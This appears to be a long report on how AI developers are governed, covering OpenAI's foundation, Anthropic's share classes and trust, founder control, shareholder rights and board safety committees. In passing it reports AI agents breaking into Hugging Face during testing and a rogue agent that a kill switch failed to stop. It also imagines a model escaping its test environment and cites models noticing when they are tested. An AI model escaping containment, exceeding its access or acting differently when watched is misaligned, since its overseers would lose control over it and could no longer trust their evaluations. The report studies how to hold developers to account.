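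The attorneys general are the only outside supervisors in this arrangement. Their monitoring was already in place when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A quarterly check was unlikely to stop an attack that developed over about nine weeks, but it might still show afterwards whether the Foundation's committee had asked the right questions.

California's lawsuit over the attack is not based on the 2025 terms, so it may show how OpenAI tested its models without settling what the Foundation must do to comply with those terms. Attorneys general also have many other duties and must win elections, and a successor might care less about AI safety. Fried expects pressure from OpenAI as well. He told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the states to change the agreement should the structure lower the price of a future stock market offering.

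### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued in 2024 to enforce its original charitable mission, which he claimed OpenAI and its leaders had abandoned. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, Gioino reports.

Donors usually cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose, because the law leaves enforcement to attorneys general. Musk got further than most donors do, but he had a conflict of interest in defending the mission because he ran a competing AI company. Since he lost, the two states' attorneys general remain the main outside enforcers of the Foundation's purpose.

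### Anthropic's five classes of shares

OpenAI gives one foundation the powers that Anthropic divides among several groups. Anthropic's registration statement, filed in October 2026, describes five classes of common stock. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that the arrangement has no direct precedent among listed companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

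| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share; 49.9% of the votes on general matters in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
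| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

The directors the trust elects are called Class T directors. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, the trust could elect only one of five directors, and its share of the board grew as time passed and the company raised money. The trust cannot vote on any other shareholder matter.

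The founders' 50.1% counts in general shareholder matters, including shareholder proposals and the election of all directors except Class T directors. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how to use the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The percentage stays the same when Anthropic issues more Class A shares. According to Financial Express, each founder's ordinary stock carries another 1.6% of the total votes. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61%.

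A founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the time of the offering and still keep their vote in Founder LLC, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The remaining 2% of a typical founder's holding would have been worth nearly $400 million at the offering price. A founder who kept only that much would therefore still have a large financial interest in Anthropic, and would have as much say over the Class F share as one who had sold nothing.

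The Class F share will disappear once most of the founders have left. According to KSL, the directors will then be split into three groups serving three-year terms, which will make the board slower to replace. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

The trust also affects investors' protection under stock exchange rules. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust is meant to make the board more independent, but its control of the board has allowed an insider to help choose some directors.

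### How the trust can be overruled or changed

Morley and colleagues describe three ways of changing the trust's original terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the right to choose most of the board, they could also agree on one with the directors. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

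Anthropic called the last route a "failsafe". The company wanted a way to correct mistakes in a new arrangement, but it did not want investors to be able to abolish the trust just as the stakes became high, so it made the required majority larger as the trust gained power. In June 2026, before the company published its listing terms, Gioino reported that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

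Anthropic's stock market listing gave its insiders much more influence over this check. thezvi interprets the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Shareholders other than the founders have less than 40% of the votes on general matters, so they could not reach even a simple majority of those votes by themselves. Outside investors who thought the trustees were harming the company would need the founders' help.

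The employees' role in this depends on the Class E shares, which, according to thezvi, Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. This gives more votes to people who have given up some of their own gains from a risky launch. They may still care about the share price, because a higher price means more money for the causes they chose.

### Who can sue the trustees

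The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees run it to achieve a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's, so the trustees must use their powers to make the company strike the balance that its public benefit status requires.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, so it lacks the beneficiaries who, in an ordinary trust, can take careless trustees to court. Delaware law therefore allows its founding agreement to name others who can enforce it. In the 2023 version, these were the company and groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough, according to Morley and colleagues. A person injured by one of Anthropic's models could not sue the trustees for choosing bad directors, even though the trust exists partly for that person's benefit.

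This gives the trustees more reason to worry about doing too much for safety than too little, because investors are the outsiders most likely to sue. A suit over either would be difficult, since the trust's purpose is broad enough to justify very different decisions. The trust is also not a charity, so attorneys general do not supervise it the way they supervise the OpenAI Foundation.

The other check on trustees is their short tenure. They serve one-year terms, and the trustees in office choose their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees can therefore easily drop a colleague they have lost confidence in, but outsiders have no say in the choice.

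### What the trustees have done so far

The trust's best-documented work is choosing people. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The only one of the five who remains is the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who comes from global health.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. By July the trust also included Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The physicist Christopher Stubbs filled the fifth seat in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds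 former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

These trustees know a lot about public institutions, but none is mainly known for technical work on AI safety. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may matter when trustees must decide whether directors misread a complicated test result. They can ask Anthropic for expert help, but they would then rely on the company whose judgment they are questioning.

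The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. They do not appear to have removed any director over a safety decision. Anthropic said from the beginning that it did not expect them to intervene in everyday commercial choices, so the lack of removals could mean either that the directors have done well or that the trustees are reluctant to act.

### A dispute over a risky release

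Suppose Anthropic's board has seven members and the trustees chose four of them. All seven approve the release of a model that has repeatedly broken out of its test environment. The trustees decide to replace their four directors, and the founders object.

The trustees would first need to know what the board had seen. Under the 2023 terms, they can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, which should cover the test results and the board's papers. The company can withhold some material, for example to protect confidential information about customers. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain major corporate actions. If a model release is not one of those, they may learn about the problem only after customers have started using the model.

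The trustees could then remove the four directors and elect new ones without the founders' consent. The new directors would have a four-to-three majority and could withdraw the model, order further tests or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. They would not have to follow the trustees' wishes, because directors owe their duties to the company. They might be unable to make some decisions alone, since Gioino reports that certain matters need more than a simple majority of the board. The other three directors who approved the release would keep their seats as long as the founders supported them.

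If the founders went to court, they would probably lose. The company has the right to enforce the trust's terms, but the four new directors would decide whether it sued. The founders could try to sue as a group of long-standing shareholders, but they would have to persuade a judge that it was improper for trustees with a safety mission to replace directors over a safety failure.

A vote would be more promising. If thezvi is right about the filing, the founders could overrule the trust with enough employees' support and then reinstate the old directors, so the employees would decide the dispute. Some might have joined Anthropic because of its caution and side with the trustees, while others might trust the founders' technical judgment more than a former central banker's.

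The founders could also threaten to resign, and Anthropic would struggle without them because they include its chief executive, president, chief science officer, chief architect and chief compute officer. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured investors and clients in 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time. He was too confident, because no share structure can stop people from leaving. But Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to reverse a board decision with a vote, without having to threaten the company's survival as OpenAI's employees did.

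The trustees would therefore have a good chance against the founders alone but a poor one if employees sided with the founders. They would need to explain the evidence to employees as soon as they acted, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023.

### Do these guardians harm what they protect?

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think such arrangements are dangerous even when the people in charge mean well. They call these people mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees who can override investors for a social purpose. Their main example outside AI is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

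Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to let independent directors protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. These directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them. In 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected, and it faced counter-boycotts and lawsuits. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which was the result the directors had most wanted to avoid. Unilever later separated from its whole ice cream business.

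Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman because they didn't trust him to lead the company safely. Gioino quotes Fried as saying that Altman is still in charge, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading safety researchers are gone. In Fried's view, the directors frightened investors and made OpenAI less safe.

The Ben & Jerry's boycott cannot account for all of Unilever's loss. Unilever also faced rising costs in 2021, and its shares fell sharply in January 2022 after it bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

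The sample is also very small. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind. One is Anthropic, whose trust has yet to face a serious conflict. Similar arrangements have lasted much longer in Denmark, where the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three-quarters of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk. In 2025 the foundation used those votes to force out most of the board after a disagreement. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation has a large financial stake in the company, so it loses money when the company does, which may make it more careful.

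A defender of guardians can also reply that neither group was beyond control. Unilever found a way around Ben & Jerry's directors within about a year, and OpenAI's employees and investors defeated its board in less than a week. In both cases the guardians were too weak to finish what they had started. Fried could still be right that they damaged their own missions, but their weakness suggests a different remedy. A company could give its guardians better information and clearer authority over a few decisions, so that they need not resort to dismissing someone.

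The harm to the mission is a more serious objection than the investors' losses. Anthropic's prospectus had warned investors of the risk, and they could allow for it when deciding what to pay for the shares, but the public had no such choice.

Fried preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors could remove the trustees if they went too far, and he expected the threat alone to moderate them. The listing weakens that argument because the power to overrule the trustees now lies mostly with founders and employees, who may share the trustees' priorities. Outside investors therefore have little protection if all three groups agree to a costly delay. The public also has little protection if the founders and employees favour a dangerous release.

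### Can a company govern catastrophic risk by itself?

According to Board Agenda, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that OpenAI's crisis shows no form of corporate governance can be a lasting substitute for public control of catastrophic risks. If an AI system became uncontrollable, a well-meaning board might try to shut it down too late.

Tallarita also doubted that independent directors would be enough before that point. Directors with no financial stake in a company are free to protect the public but may have no particular incentive to do so. He suggested outside scrutiny of boards' decisions and rewards tied to social goals. He also wanted AI companies to look for directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology, because a board full of AI experts may share the developers' blind spots. By that standard, Anthropic's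 mix of trustees looks like a strength, although it leaves them more dependent on others for technical advice.

The best reply is that governments also need someone inside the company. A regulator cannot attend every discussion about a model, and laws such as California's leave many safety decisions to the developer. Directors can act on a bad test result the same day, without waiting for a legislature to decide which tests to require. Tallarita partly agreed, since he thought good corporate governance could help while governments prepared to take over.

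His main point still holds despite the reply. Anthropic's trustees can choose directors who would delay a dangerous model, but they cannot stop a competitor from releasing a similar one. They also cannot set a minimum standard for the industry or compensate people injured by another company's model. A government can do all three, though it may do them badly or late.

The 2025 agreement with OpenAI combines the two approaches, because public officials used their legal powers to shape the company's internal rules and then stayed on to monitor it. They could do this because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed their cooperation to restructure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX were never charities, so attorneys general have no similar way to demand changes to their boards.

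## What shareholders can do and what they owe

Google, Meta and SpaceX have no appointing body, so only their shareholders can replace their boards. Ordinary shareholders at any developer can press for safety by voting, proposing resolutions, inspecting records, bringing derivative suits and selling their shares, but they have no duty to do so. A controlling shareholder, who has enough votes or influence to direct the company, has much more power and owes a duty of loyalty.

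### Voting against a founder

Mark Zuckerberg's founder shares in Meta carry ten votes each. *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion* (Behar, 2026) estimates that he has about 61% of the votes and 13% of the company. On that estimate, all the other shareholders together could not outvote him.

Musk's control of SpaceX is firmer than Larry Page and Sergey Brin's control of Alphabet. Page and Brin have a majority only when they vote together, so the other shareholders could win a vote if either man joined them. SpaceX's figures in the table date from its offering in June 2026.

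| | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of the votes | About 61% | Just over half, split between two people | 82.4% |
| Most votes that everyone else could cast | About 39% | Just under half | 17.6% |
| Holding needed to propose a resolution | $2,000 of shares for three years, or more for a shorter period | Same as Meta | 3% of voting shares for six months, about $53 billion |
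| Holding needed to bring a derivative suit | Any | Any | 3% of the shares |
| Class actions by shareholders | Allowed | Allowed | Banned by the bylaws, but the ban is largely untested in court |

A shareholder resolution is usually only a request, which directors can ignore even if it passes. Its main use is to show the board how many investors share a concern. In 2024, resolutions asking for reports on the use of AI won 37.5% of the votes at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix, neither of which has a controlling founder. Resolutions about false information made with generative AI each won less than a fifth of the votes at Meta and Alphabet that year.

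These resolutions asked for different things, so the gap is only a rough measure of the founders' influence. But a resolution at a founder-controlled company can get a low total despite wide support among other shareholders. Because Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes, a resolution that won 18% of the total would have had almost half of the votes he did not control.

Meta investors tried again in May 2026 with a resolution asking the board to study whether it could tie senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety* (2026) says the 13 investors who joined its client in filing the resolution held $800 million of Meta stock.

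Even this limited power may shrink. Behar says that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, has begun a proceeding to rescind Rule 14a-8, which lets small shareholders put resolutions on a company's ballot. SpaceX has gone further under a Texas law passed in 2025. Manesh (2026), in *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out*, argues that this opt-out may outlast the attention given to Musk's extra votes.

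SpaceX requires anyone proposing a resolution to hold 3% of the voting shares and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can do this without asking Musk for his support. These rules don't apply to nominating directors, but Musk has enough votes to defeat any candidate he dislikes. SpaceX expects somebody to eventually challenge in court the Texas law that permits these requirements.

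### Meta's settlement and the resolutions that came before it

Meta announced its settlement over children's safety on 26 August 2026, during a trial. RTTNews' *Meta, 52 State Attorneys General Establish New Teen Online Safety Standard* (2026) reports that $5.3 billion of the settlement's roughly $18 billion depends on two conditions. Behar puts the total at $17.1 billion, which would fall to about $12 billion if YouTube and TikTok decline to join.

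Behar, who runs the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, connects the settlement to resolutions that Meta had resisted. The group filed resolutions at the company for five years starting in 2019, the first about images of child sexual abuse on Facebook. Behar says a 2021 resolution on how the company governed content won 63.1% of the votes cast by independent shareholders but only 19% of the total. He blames Zuckerberg's control for the harm to children and the cost to shareholders.

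Behar is defending his own group's campaign, and the connection is looser than he suggests. The states accused Meta of designing its platforms to addict children and of collecting data from users under 13. As You Sow's resolutions dealt mainly with abuse images, trafficking and harmful content, and Behar complains that the settlement does not address sex trafficking. The resolutions show that many investors wanted the board to examine harm on Meta's platforms years before the settlement. Nobody can know whether such a review would have led Meta to change the features the states later challenged.

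State officials sued Meta and obtained child-safety measures that shareholders had failed to win by voting. Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* reports that Meta agreed to a default two-hour daily limit and an overnight lockout for users under 18, and only a parent can remove either restriction. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and will be able to communicate directly with the attorneys general. A judge still had to approve the agreement.

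A resolution can also put directors on notice. One that raised a general worry about AI would probably carry little weight in an oversight suit, as the Boeing shareholders found with their general warnings. Directors would find it harder to disregard a resolution that identified a specific legal violation, because they could not claim they had not been told.

### Inspecting records, suing and selling

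A founder's votes cannot block a request for records, so inspection is one of the more useful shareholder powers at a controlled company. Delaware's Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) narrowed this power in March 2025. Shareholders can normally see minutes, board materials and the questionnaires that directors complete about their independence. They must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

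A shareholder investigating a model's escape from its test environment could ask for the slides shown to the board's safety committee, but she usually would not get the engineers' messages from the night of the escape. A court can order the company to hand over more only if she shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the extra records are necessary and essential. If the company did not keep minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

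SB 21 also makes derivative suits harder. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, a court must presume that she is disinterested in any deal to which she is not a party. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) describes a ruling by Vice Chancellor Lori Will that the presumption applies beyond the section of the law that contains it. If other judges agree, a shareholder in Meta or Alphabet will need stronger evidence that directors are too close to a founder to decide whether the company should sue.

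Selling shares is simple but has little effect on a rich company. Another investor pays the seller, so the company loses no money directly. A lower share price can make it harder to raise money or to pay staff in stock, but Anthropic had about $250 billion in reserve when its shares fell below their offering price, according to Mint. Selling also passes the risk of a safety failure to the buyer without reducing it.

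### Why controlling shareholders owe more

Ordinary shareholders may vote in their own interest. If a hedge fund votes against a safety resolution because it wants a quick profit, it breaches no duty to the company, even if a disaster follows. A small shareholder cannot use its vote to direct the company or take other investors' money, so the law has little reason to restrict how it votes.

A controlling shareholder can use the company to enrich himself at the other shareholders' expense. For example, a founder could have the developer he controls rent a data centre he owns at twice the market price. The other shareholders would pay most of the extra cost and could not outvote him. Delaware therefore treated controlling shareholders much like directors, who owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its other shareholders (Mayer Brown, 2025).

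Controllers still have considerable freedom when they vote. In a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, the Court of Chancery held that a controller may refuse to sell or vote against a change without breaching any duty. But a controller who votes to change the company's position must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence.

Under that ruling, Zuckerberg can vote down every safety resolution without being disloyal. He would have less protection if he used his votes to change how the company is run, for example by removing directors because they had delayed a dangerous model. SB 21 has since weakened this restraint, because controllers no longer owe damages for carelessness, even if the charter has no exculpation clause. A shareholder seeking damages would have to prove disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit.

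A controlling shareholder's duty of loyalty does little to prevent safety failures, because a reckless launch that raises the value of everyone's shares gives the controller no special benefit. The duty matters more when the controller's private interests explain the risk, for example if a controlling founder cuts spending on safety tests so that the company can pay inflated rent to a data centre he owns.

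### Delaware's new rules for deals with controllers

Before SB 21, a controller who wanted a court to defer to a deal such as the data centre lease needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the independent shareholders. Without both approvals, the controller risked having to prove that the deal was entirely fair. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this rule in 2024, in a case about the dating company Match Group.

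One of those approvals is now enough for most deals. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a court cannot block the lease or award damages for breach of fiduciary duty if a committee of at least two disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved the lease in good faith and without gross negligence. The same protection applies if the deal depends on a vote of the disinterested shareholders and they approve it. A deal that satisfies neither condition is still protected if it is fair. A controller who wants to buy out the other shareholders and take the company private still needs both approvals, unless the price and process are fair.

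Ordinary shareholders lost influence as a result. A controller used to have a strong reason to seek their approval, in one of the few votes he could not win with his own shares, but he can now rely on a committee instead.

Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the law after the company bought $117 million of assets from its controller. He argued that the law removed part of the Court of Chancery's power and eliminated claims shareholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*, Reed Smith reports. The law also covers past deals, except where a lawsuit was complete or pending by 17 February 2025, according to Mondaq.

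A new lawsuit against Zuckerberg and Meta's directors may test the revised rules. Union pension funds and other investors are challenging a plan for non-voting shares, which they claim would let him sell billions of dollars of stock while strengthening his control, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. If a court considers the plan a special benefit to him, the defendants' best protection may be a proper review by a committee.

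### Who counts as a controller

SB 21 defines a controlling shareholder as someone who meets any of these conditions:

- They control a majority of the votes in board elections, or in the election of directors who together hold a majority of the board's votes.
- They have a right to choose a majority of the board.
- They hold at least a third of the votes and have enough authority over management to match the power of a majority owner.

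A founder with most of the votes, such as Zuckerberg, is clearly a controlling shareholder. Page and Brin are a harder case, because each has only about a quarter of Alphabet's votes. Delaware courts would treat them as a control group if they had an agreement, arrangement or understanding to act together. Voting the same way for years would be evidence of an understanding, but they may have done so because they hold similar views.

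Anthropic's seven co-founders have a formal arrangement, Founder LLC, which casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. It probably qualifies as a controlling shareholder, though its lawyers could argue that it does not vote "generally" in board elections when another body elects the majority of directors. Even if a court accepted this, the founders could qualify as a group under the last condition, because they hold well over a third of the votes and run the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a controller because it elects the other four directors. The founders have far more opportunity than the trust to benefit at other shareholders' expense, since the trust has no financial stake.

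A supplier of computing power can have great influence over a developer without holding votes. For example, a cloud company that provides most of a developer's computing could threaten to cut it off unless the board releases a model early. Under Delaware's older test, a shareholder could be a controller by exercising actual control over the company's business (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Bainbridge warned in *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions* that courts were widening the definition of a controller so much that they might eventually apply it to someone who owned no stock.

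Some judges had also asked whether a person controlled a particular deal rather than the whole company. Pollman and Will (2025) traced this idea through a chain of trial court decisions and argued that Delaware should abandon it. Delaware largely did so in SB 21. The cloud company would not be a controller under the statute without a third of the votes or a right to choose most of the board.

The new test is easier to apply, but it leaves out the power a supplier has over an AI company that depends on its computing. A shareholder could still sue the supplier for knowingly helping directors breach their duties, but driving a hard bargain is not enough to support that claim. If the directors considered the supplier's threat and honestly decided that the company needed the computing, they probably breached no duty, in which case the supplier would not be liable either.

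### Tesla's shareholders and xAI

In June 2024 several Tesla shareholders, including a pension fund for bakers and truck drivers, sued Musk and Tesla's directors on the company's behalf. They accused Musk of disloyalty for founding xAI while he was Tesla's chief executive. According to Quartz, they alleged that he moved important AI employees from Tesla to xAI and redirected Nvidia chips intended for Tesla. They also claimed that he built AI products at xAI that Tesla had planned to build itself.

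The shareholders quoted Musk's statement that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI unless he had about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. They alleged that the board let him build elsewhere and create billions of dollars in value for another company.

As a director and the chief executive of Tesla, Musk owed the company loyalty whether or not he was also a controller. Directors and officers cannot take a business opportunity that belongs to their company. Musk could argue that xAI was a different business, that Tesla had no claim to every AI project he worked on, or that the chips would otherwise have sat idle. The allegations illustrate how a loyalty claim works, but no court appears to have decided this one on the merits.

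The suit concerns Tesla's money rather than the safety of xAI's models. If a founder moved a developer's best safety engineers to his private company, a similar suit would seek to recover only the value the developer lost.

In October 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business, said its board had formed a special committee to evaluate a possible combination with Tesla. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* adds that Tesla formed its own committee to explore a deeper relationship with SpaceX. Musk leads both companies, so each committee needs to be independent of him to protect the other shareholders.

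### SpaceX's protection under Texas law

Tesla and SpaceX are both now incorporated in Texas. Tesla moved after a Delaware court cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay package, which Delaware's Supreme Court later restored, according to CNA's *SpaceX would get enhanced protection from Texas laws, filing says* (2026). Texas courts have been less willing than Delaware's to hold that controlling shareholders owe duties to other shareholders. Musk's position as a director and officer may therefore be a clearer basis for a suit than his 82.4% of SpaceX's votes.

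Few SpaceX shareholders could bring a derivative suit, because the company requires a 3% stake, the highest threshold Texas allows. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) valued that stake at about $37 billion, based on an earlier company valuation of $1.25 trillion. At the offering price, the stake would be worth about $53 billion.

SpaceX's bylaws also change where and how shareholders can sue. Most disputes must go to the Texas Business Court, without a jury. If that court rules that it has no jurisdiction over a claim, the claim normally goes to binding arbitration in Houston. Fraud claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 will probably end up in arbitration this way, because the act reserves them for federal courts. SpaceX argues that the Business Court can hear them, but concedes that its argument is untested.

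In either place, each shareholder must sue alone or on the company's behalf. Suppose SpaceX falsely told investors that outsiders had tested its AI models, and 100,000 people each lost $2,000 when the truth emerged. A class action could seek the full $200 million. Without one, hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $2,000, so most of the loss would go uncompensated.

The National Law Review's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* reports that the bylaws had not yet faced a significant test in court. Their ban on class actions is strongest in arbitration, where federal law supports it. Shareholders have better arguments against the ban in the Business Court, including that federal securities law forbids companies from making investors waive their rights. Delaware has statutes meant to stop its companies from adopting similar arbitration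 rules.

In a letter of 13 May, before the offering, New York's state and city comptrollers and the California public employees' pension fund criticised the limits on lawsuits and on removing Musk, among other features, according to The Texas Lawbook. Investors still bought $75 billion of shares, as Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer* records, so the objections to these terms did little to hurt the company's fundraising.

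These rules would leave shareholders other than Musk almost no way to hold careless directors to account. Defenders can argue that the rules also protect a cautious board, because an investor who lost money when SpaceX delayed a dangerous model would face the same 3% threshold as one who wanted the delay. But Musk could replace the cautious directors.

### Should shareholders pay for the harm?

Shareholders rarely have to pay for the harm their company causes. Under limited liability, they can lose what they invested, but creditors and victims cannot pursue their other assets. If a safety failure does more damage than the company can pay for, the victims bear the rest.

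*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), by the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, proposes ending shareholders' limited liability to people whom a company injures. Shareholders would pay any damages that the company could not, each in proportion to their holding. Banks and other lenders would still have no claim on shareholders, because lenders can negotiate for protection before they lend, while people injured in an accident cannot negotiate beforehand.

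Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion when one of its models disables a power grid and causes $300 billion of damage. The accident ruins the business, which can pay only $100 billion. Today the victims would lose the remaining $200 billion. Under the proposal, shareholders would owe it as follows:

| Shareholder | Share of the company | Payment to victims |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 13% | $26 billion |
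| Pension fund | 1% | $2 billion |
| Small investor with $10,000 of stock | 0.000001% | $2,000 |

The small investor would also lose the $10,000, for a total loss of $12,000. She would not have to cover a share that the founder could not pay. Hansmann and Kraakman thought this limit important, because investors would otherwise need to check how rich their fellow shareholders were.

Their main argument is that investors who had to pay for disasters would pay less for shares in a dangerous company, making it more expensive for the company to raise money. A developer could lower that cost by showing that its models were safe. Ordinary shareholders would not need to win a vote, because they would already take account of the danger to outsiders when deciding whether to buy or sell.

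The economist and lawyer Joseph Grundfest replied in 1992 that investors would find ways around the rule. Shares in dangerous companies would move to foreign owners whom American courts could not easily reach, or to people and companies with few other assets. Wealthier investors could use financial contracts to profit from the shares without owning them. Courts would also have to collect money from millions of people, many of whom would owe less than it cost to pursue them.

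Until 1931, California made shareholders liable for a proportionate share of their company's debts, and companies there still raised money. This suggests that the rule is workable, at least on a smaller scale. But investors then could not move their holdings as quickly or cheaply as they can now, and no California company had millions of shareholders around the world.

The proposal also works poorly for founder-controlled companies. A founder with 61% of the votes and 13% of the shares would make the decision but pay only 13% of the shortfall. Investors who had voted for stricter safety rules would pay most of the rest. A legislature could instead divide the shortfall by votes, which would make the founder liable for $122 billion. He probably couldn't pay that much, but he would have a strong reason to insure against the risk or give up some control.

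Neither version could fully cover the damage from the worst disasters. If a model caused $50 trillion of damage, few shareholders could pay their part, and share prices would reflect only what shareholders could afford to lose. Investors may also misjudge the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Proportional liability would therefore work best for accidents whose damage exceeds a company's assets but not its shareholders' wealth.

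## Safety committees, audit and the information a board receives

Shareholders, trustees and judges assess a board partly by what it knew. Directors cannot fairly be held accountable for a danger that managers kept from them, that they lacked the expertise to recognise, or that they had no practical way to stop.

### Information that managers do not filter

Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that executives may tell directors what they want to hear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* describes boards whose only information about AI is a "sanitized" two-page update each quarter. These boards are mostly at companies that use AI rather than build it.

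A more specific warning may not have reached OpenAI's board. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Nobody has shown that a director saw those emails, although the directors have presumably known of the allegation since the newspaper published it on 29 September 2026.

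A safety report can be wrong even if it reaches the board unfiltered. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that models may notice when the company is testing them, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A board could therefore receive every test result and still not know how a model behaves when it does not detect a test.

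### Expertise to judge it

Directors who read that a model passed its tests need to know enough to ask whether it was safe or had recognised that it was being tested. Surveys cited by CLS Blue Sky Blog suggest that few directors know enough. Two-thirds said their boards did not know enough about AI, and 23% described themselves as fluent in it. The surveys covered companies in general, and frontier developers can recruit better-informed directors.

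Knowledge of AI may not be enough. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned in 2026, wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. People from those industries know how to plan for a machine and its backup failing at the same time.

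### Power to stop a training run or release

A board can legally overrule its executives on almost anything, but it may act too late. Under OpenAI's published safety framework, executives make the final decision on a model and the board can reverse it. Reversal works when OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, but if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can take them back. Requiring directors' approval before a release would avoid this problem.

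An order to halt training also needs a working mechanism. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson cited a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

Directors also need some confidence that they will keep their seats after an unpopular decision. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholder vote. A single co-founder could therefore block the dissolution, though the trustees could still replace the four directors they appoint.

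### The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

A board safety committee is a group of directors responsible for supervising the safety of the company's AI systems. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he was helping to supervise his own management. He left the committee that September.

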